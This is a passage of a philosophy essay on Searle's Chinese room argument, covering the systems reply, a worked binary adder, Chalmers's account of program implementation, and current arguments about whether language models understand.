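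Searle agreed that Haugeland's demon could stimulate all of a woman's neurons without any loss of understanding, but he denied that a man turning valves could produce understanding. The patient with the radio-controlled neurons is between these two cases. To say where understanding stops, Searle would need to know which of a neuron's powers are needed for it, and he admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces mental phenomena.

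Even if Chalmers is right, his argument gives less support for understanding in the original room than in the pipes. It applies to systems that share a brain's fine-grained organisation, provided that such copies are possible at all. The pipes are supposed to copy every synapse, but Schank's program didn't copy anyone's neurons. A rulebook could produce a native speaker's answers by a quite different process, and we couldn't then use the argument to judge whether the system understood them.

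### The brain or the person

In 1988 Boden answered a version of the story in which Searle sits inside a robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives come from the robot's camera, and some that he sends out move its arms, but he doesn't know this. Boden said that he is then playing the part of the robot's brain. She thought that people understand English and brains don't, and she called the brain the causal basis of intelligence and the person its bearer. On her view, Searle's ignorance of what the robot sees would be no more surprising than a brain's, and the question is whether the robot understands.

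If she is right, the Churchlands' example needs a small correction, because the person understands English and neither the brain nor any neuron does. The part-to-whole inference still fails, and the brain is a second counterexample, since it is also a part of the person.

Her objection is less welcome to defenders of the systems reply, because they have to say what in the room corresponds to a person. The system of operator, rulebook and paper takes in and sends out signals, but it has never seen a hamburger or been hungry, so it seems like a brain without a body. Asking whether the system understands Chinese might then be the same mistake as asking whether a brain does, and a robot with the whole room in its head would be a better candidate for understanding.

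Searle couldn't hold the room's lack of a body against it, because he thought that meaning depends on what happens inside the head. He thought that his brain understood English, and he wrote in 1980 that a brain kept alive in a vat could have exactly the mental states he had, although most of its beliefs would be false. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that such a brain couldn't even wonder whether it was in a vat, because its words would have no connection with real vats. If Putnam is right, a system may need contact with the world before its words are about anything, and the room has hardly any such contact.

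## A computer and a stomach

Searle meant the room to represent a computer, so the computer is the whole that matters most to his argument. Engineers know what every part of a computer does, and we can follow a few of those parts as they work out a sum.

### Seven gates and a sum

Computers write numbers with only two digits, 0 and 1, which they represent as low and high voltages. Each place is worth twice as much as the place to its right, so 11 means 2 + 1 = 3, 01 means 1, and 100 means 4. The voltages pass through gates, tiny circuits that turn one or more inputs into an output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate only if at least one is, and an XOR gate only if exactly one is.

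To add 3 and 1 in binary, the machine starts with the right-hand column, where both digits are 1. A half adder, which consists of an XOR gate and an AND gate, produces a 0 for that column and carries 1. The left-hand column then has three digits to add: 1, 0 and the carried 1. A full adder, made of five more gates, adds them and again produces 0 and carries 1.

| Gate | Inputs | Output | Where the output goes |
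|---|---|---|---|
| Half adder, XOR | 1 and 1 | 0 | Right-hand digit of the answer |
| Half adder, AND | 1 and 1 | 1 | Carried to the full adder |
| Full adder, first XOR | 1 and 0 | 1 | Second XOR and second AND |
| Full adder, first AND | 1 and 0 | 0 | OR |
| Full adder, second XOR | 1 and 1 | 0 | Middle digit of the answer |
| Full adder, second AND | 1 and 1 | 1 | OR |
| Full adder, OR | 0 and 1 | 1 | Left-hand digit of the answer |

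The answer is 100 in binary, or 4. None of the seven gates added 3 and 1, since each has a single output and the answer has three digits.

A defender of Searle might say that some of the gates add a little, so the circuit only does more of what its parts do. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, points out that we can describe the switches in an XOR gate as doing either logic or addition. But an XOR gate gives 0 for 1 + 1, so as an adder it gets one of its four possible sums wrong, while the circuit gets all 16 of its sums right.

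### The operator as a processor

A computer's processor contains many such circuits. It fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out, stores the result and fetches the next instruction. The operator does much the same with his rulebook and paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey argued in 1986 that the person in the room is therefore just the processor of a larger system.

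In his 1990 article, Searle called the rulebook the "program", the baskets of symbols the "data base" and himself the "computer". But an ordinary computer has its program and data inside it, and its processor can't open a photograph without memory. Searle gave the name of the whole machine to the person who does the work of one component, the processor. Searching a laptop's processor and finding no photographs wouldn't disprove that the laptop holds 10,000 of them.

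The comparison isn't perfect, because the operator understands English and a processor understands nothing. Müller explains the difference with Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with one. The operator follows rules, while a processor only acts in accordance with them, like a vending machine that drops a can when someone inserts coins and presses a button. Haugeland disagreed, because he thought we could make sense of a computer running a program only if its processor responded to the instructions as meaningful. Müller has the better case, since the adder works by ordinary causes, without anyone having to understand anything.

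So the room contains a person, which a computer does not, and Searle asks whether that person understands Chinese. Boden thought this encouraged readers to see the system from the point of view of whoever carries out the steps. In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, first published in 2007, Müller suggests that the story might not work at all against Rodney Brooks's robots, because they have no central agent. Removing the operator means that Searle needs an argument about the machine itself, but it doesn't show that the machine understands.

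### An argument without parts

Searle had such an argument, and it is his strongest. He set it out most fully in 1990, as four axioms and four conclusions. The table rewords them slightly.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Axiom 1. Programs are formal, or syntactic. | Programmers define them by rules for handling symbols, whatever the symbols stand for. |
| Axiom 2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics. | Searle calls this an obvious fact. |
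| Axiom 3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. | The Chinese room, and what the two words mean |
| Conclusion 1. Programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. | Axioms 1, 2 and 3 |
| Axiom 4. Brains cause minds. | Neurobiology |
| Conclusion 2. Anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's. | Axiom 4 |
| Conclusion 3. An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, and couldn't do it just by running a program. | Conclusions 1 and 2 |
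| Conclusion 4. Human brains don't produce minds solely by running a program. | Conclusion 1 and axiom 4 |

The first four lines, which make the familiar case against strong AI, involve no comparison between a part and a whole. If a house has no windows or lamps, you can conclude that it is dark inside without checking the kitchen, because the reason applies to the whole house. Searle's reason likewise applies to the whole system. The operator has all the symbols and rules but can't get from them to what the symbols mean. Including the paper and the baskets adds more symbols and more space to write them, but no new way of reaching a meaning. So if axiom 3 is true, the program can't be enough to make the system understand Chinese, even if every inference from the operator to the system is invalid. This is why Searle could say that the systems reply fails on "purely logical grounds".

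The argument then depends entirely on axiom 3, and using the room to support that axiom would be circular. Searle also appeals to the meanings of the words. He wrote that axiom 3 is "at one level" true by definition, and in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he called it a "simple logical truth". Logicians do keep syntax and semantics apart. They first specify the symbols of a formal language and the rules for combining them, and only then say what the symbols mean.

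But if axiom 3 is true by definition, because "syntax" means whatever is left of a symbol when you ignore its meaning, axiom 1 becomes harder to defend. Axiom 1 must then mean that a running program has nothing except syntax, and we know only that programmers can define the program without mentioning meanings. A locksmith can define a key entirely by its shape, but the finished key still has a weight and opens a particular door. Cole, Dennett, Boden and Chalmers similarly argued that a computer running a program is a physical machine with causes and effects, and so isn't "syntax alone". Searle's reply to the Churchlands applies here too. On his view, those further properties belong to the hardware, which strong AI treats as irrelevant.

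The philosopher Tim Crane argued in 1991 that Searle begs the question by simply denying the central thesis of AI, that thinking is formal symbol manipulation. Crane still thought the denial was correct. He suggested that an operator who had memorised everything and then started acting among Chinese people would soon realise what the symbols meant. If so, the operator fails to understand the symbols for lack of contact with the world, which the system in its closed room also lacks.

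Even if all the axioms are true, they prove less than Searle wanted. Conclusion 1 is that a program is not enough for a mind, but a system that runs a program might still have a mind because of something else about it. Searle accepted this when the Churchlands suggested that a big enough gymnasium might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity. He called that "a possibility" but said it had nothing to do with computation. His strongest argument thus leaves open whether the gymnasium or the room understands Chinese for some reason other than its program. To rule that out, he has to rely on his claims about the causal powers of brains, or on his sense that the idea is absurd.

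### Less understanding than the operator

Müller agrees with Searle's critics that the system's ignorance doesn't follow from the operator's. But he thinks they still have to explain how the system understands Chinese when the operator doesn't. He also thinks Searle was too generous in giving the operator advantages that a real computer lacks. The operator understands his instructions, wants to learn Chinese, and knows that it is a language whose symbols refer to things. Müller concludes there is "even less reason" to believe the whole system understands.

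Müller's reason is that meaning requires desire. The word "gold" has causal connections with the metal, but also with jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and fake gold. Following Putnam's later work, Müller argues that the word refers to the metal partly because speakers want to refer to it. A purely syntactic system doesn't want anything, so even if it had cameras and microphones, nothing would settle which of these things its word referred to.

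Müller is right that a processor has less to work with than the operator. But the dispute is about the whole system, and we can't assume that it has no desires because the part that handles its symbols has none. People can want to learn Chinese even though none of their neurons do. Müller replies that brains must do something besides compute, and he suggests that desire is what computation lacks. He may be right, but the claim that no computation could produce a desire is about as controversial as axiom 3. His request for an explanation is harder to dismiss, and saying that the operator is only the processor doesn't provide one.

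### Which program does a stomach run?

Searle's reductio about the stomach doesn't rely on a claim about wholes and parts either. It works only if stomachs run programs, and Searle thought a stomach runs any number of them.

According to strong AI, however, the *right* program is enough. To get his absurd result, Searle has to show that a stomach runs a program of the right kind, not just some program. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), Chalmers accepts that every physical system runs some program, since anything runs the program that has one state and stays in it. But he denies that every system runs every program.

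On his account, a physical system runs a program when its causal structure mirrors the program's formal structure. You first match the system's physical states with the program's states. Each of the program's rules specifies the next state and output for a given state and input. For every rule, including those the system never happens to use, the matching physical state and input must reliably cause the matching next state and output.

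The adder shows why the unused rules matter. If you arrange pebbles on a table to spell out 11, 01 and 100, somebody could describe the table as having added 3 and 1. But if you change the second number to 10, the last row of pebbles still reads 100, whereas the adder's output changes to 101, because 3 + 2 = 5. Whichever sum the adder is working out, it would also have given the right answer to any of the other 15.

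After lunch, you could likewise invent a code in which the cheese sandwich you ate means "Where do you live?" and the acid your stomach then produced means "Chengdu". But your stomach would be running the Chinese program only if a different lunch that meant "Do you like it there?" would have produced a sensible answer, and so on for every other question the program can handle. We have no reason to think any stomach works like this.

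Chalmers calculates how demanding the requirement is. A program whose state has 1,000 components, each with 10 possible values, has 10^1000 possible states and at least as many rules, and each rule specifies one of at least 10^1000 results. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states obeys all the rules is less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). A stomach isn't an arbitrary set of states, so the figure doesn't apply to it exactly, but objects clearly don't run complicated programs by accident.

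This gives critics the principled distinction between the Chinese system and a stomach that Searle thought they lacked. The system's answers depend on the questions in the way the program requires, but what leaves a stomach doesn't depend on the food in that way. The distinction holds even if the operator sees no information in either, since the adder's output would depend on its input even if nobody knew what the voltages stood for.

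In 2002 Rey made a related complaint that Searle treats functionalists as though they cared only about a system's inputs and outputs, when they also care about what happens in between. Rey himself doesn't attribute thought to everything that passes the Turing test. He sketched a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and translates what it hears into its own internal representations. A stomach does none of this. But a system that only exchanged Chinese notes might not do much of it either, so anyone who uses Rey's criteria to exclude stomachs may have to exclude the original room too.

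The reductio therefore fails, because a defender of the systems reply can consistently deny that stomachs understand. But its failure is not a reason to think that the room understands.

Searle used the stomach again in 1990, in a different argument. A computer simulation of digestion can't digest a pizza, he wrote, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of thinking to think. Chalmers agrees that the simulation can't digest a pizza. His workstation could run the same program as a stomach without digesting anything, which shows that running the program isn't what makes a process digestion. But a gate-by-gate simulation of the adder on another computer does add. Chalmers believes that minds are like addition because he thinks they depend only on the pattern of causes in a system. Searle believes they are like digestion, and the pizza example doesn't show which of them is right.

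### Is anything a computer by itself?

In 1980 Searle assumed that some things run programs, and objected only that running one wasn't enough for a mind. Later he argued that running a program is observer-relative, like being a screwdriver. Müller quotes him as saying that "everything is a digital computer at some level of description". *Searle's Argument*, a university's summary of this later view, uses the example of a nail, which we could describe as computing how far to travel into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood. The nail isn't computing anything, and on Searle's view neither is the visual system in your brain. We describe them that way because it is useful.

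Searle even claimed that, suitably interpreted, his wall was running WordStar, an early word-processing program. Putnam argued similarly in 1988 that, over any ten minutes, almost any object passes through a series of states that someone could match, one by one, to the steps of a simple program. In a commentary on Chalmers, the philosopher Frances Egan explains that if every object runs every program, then explaining the mind by the program it runs is trivial.

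This would also rescue the stomach argument. If stomachs and walls run every program, they run the one for Chinese, so strong AI implies that they understand the language. Chalmers gives the same answer as before. Matching ten minutes of a wall's history to a program is like finding the right answer in the pebbles, because it ignores what the wall would have done with different input.

Still, Searle's claim is partly true. Nothing in the adder makes a high voltage a 1 and a low voltage a 0. If an engineer reads every voltage the other way round, the inputs 11 and 01 become 00 and 10, or 0 and 2, and the output 100 becomes 011, or 3. On this reading, the circuit adds its two inputs and then adds one more, and the result is correct for all 16 pairs. Two people could use the same adder for these two calculations without either making a mistake.

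But they can't choose how the output voltages depend on the input voltages. That pattern is the same on both readings, and the pebbles lack it. Chalmers accepts that which program we say a computer is running depends a little on our interests, since the computer on his desk was running a text editor and a clock at the same time. But he insists that whether a system runs a given program is objective, and the adder example supports this.

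The adder also gives axiom 3 some support that doesn't depend on the operator. The pattern in the circuit fits reading its output as a sum or as a sum plus one, so the pattern alone doesn't determine what the symbols mean. A program that could hold a conversation would have vastly more structure and presumably allow far fewer readings. But a critic who wants exactly one reading will probably have to look outside the pattern, to the system's connections with the things its words are about.

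### "It only predicts the next word"

People now make a similar argument about language models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an intense debate between those who credit the models with human-like abilities and those who see shallow pattern matching. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), some sceptics argue that training a system merely to predict the next token prevents it from developing anything as complex as cognition. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) counts this as an error, the opposite of treating a chatbot as a person.

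Like the argument about the operator, this one starts from a low-level description of a system, in which nobody would mention understanding, and ends with the conclusion that there is none at any higher level. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "just an X" fallacy. One of their examples is the psychologist Gary Marcus's description of language models as "little more than autocomplete on steroids". They reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not *just* a basketball player. A van Gogh painting likewise consists of pigments in oil, but it is still a work of art.

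A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding our questions, the sceptic has explained the model's understanding rather than denied it. If it doesn't, they argue, the sceptic has assumed that the model understands nothing.

The second half of this is too quick. A sceptic could say that the model's text was our only reason for thinking it might understand, and that we lose this reason once we can explain the text another way. Searle argued like this in 1980 about a robot that behaves just like a person. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind, but said that once we learned a man inside was shuffling symbols by rules, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". This argument doesn't beg the question, but it proves too much.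 A complete account of a Chinese speaker's neurons would explain every word she writes without mentioning understanding, yet she would still understand Chinese.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) asks why the sceptic stops at words, rather than going further down and saying that a language model only crunches numbers. That lower description seems to leave something out, because the model's training rewards it for predicting tokens. But anyone who prefers the higher description for this reason may have similar reasons to go higher still. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Millière and Buckner, calls the sceptic's mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". The sceptic's argument works only if someone shows that a system which fits the low-level description can't have the ability in question. Searle tried to show this with Axiom 3.

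In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended a similar principle, that nobody can learn meaning from form alone. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on an underwater cable between two English speakers. It learns to predict their replies, but it has never seen the things they talk about and couldn't pick them out. Cappelen and Dever object that people often talk about things they couldn't pick out. Neither of them has been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but they can write about the mountains because other people's words connect them to the place. They think human writing connects a language model to the world in the same way.

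If they are right, the whole system has a connection with the world that Searle's argument overlooks. But someone can use words that refer to something without understanding them. The operator, for example, can copy out a Chinese sentence about hamburgers with no idea what it says.

Cappelen and Dever also advise readers to ignore the Chinese room entirely. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and think it understands their questions, and Cappelen and Dever believe this vastly outweighs anyone's reaction to an odd story. But the users' belief is no better as evidence than Searle's disbelief. Searle assumed from the beginning that the room's answers would convince everyone outside, so users would be just as convinced even if he were right.

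The models' inner workings are more informative. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we can infer little about how a model performs its training task from the task itself. Similarly, a student can pass an exam by memorising answers or by learning the subject. Some networks switch from memorising to learning. For a long time they seem only to memorise their training examples, then they abruptly start getting new ones right, usually while becoming simpler inside.

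Beckmann and Queloz's main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the model that appears when text in any of several languages mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, or when a picture shows it. The pattern is most active only for that bridge. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Beckmann and Queloz think the pattern works much like a concept, since it connects many descriptions of one thing and affects what the model writes. They treat this as the first of three levels of understanding. At the second, a model keeps track of facts about the world, and at the third, it finds a principle that connects them.

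We learn more about the whole system from this than we could from the operator. If he worked through the same model by hand, he would multiply the numbers in this pattern without suspecting that they had anything to do with a bridge. If somebody made those numbers larger, he would carry on as before, while the answers started to be about San Francisco. Searle could say that the pattern only connects symbols with other symbols, so it is more syntax. Cappelen and Dever, who are sure that language models understand, also deny that this kind of research can reveal mental states.

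Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that the models understand as people do. They find that models with more sophisticated mechanisms also rely on memorised passages and shallow correlations, so a good answer could come from either. You would have to examine the system's workings to find out which, because the operator wouldn't know and the answer might look the same.
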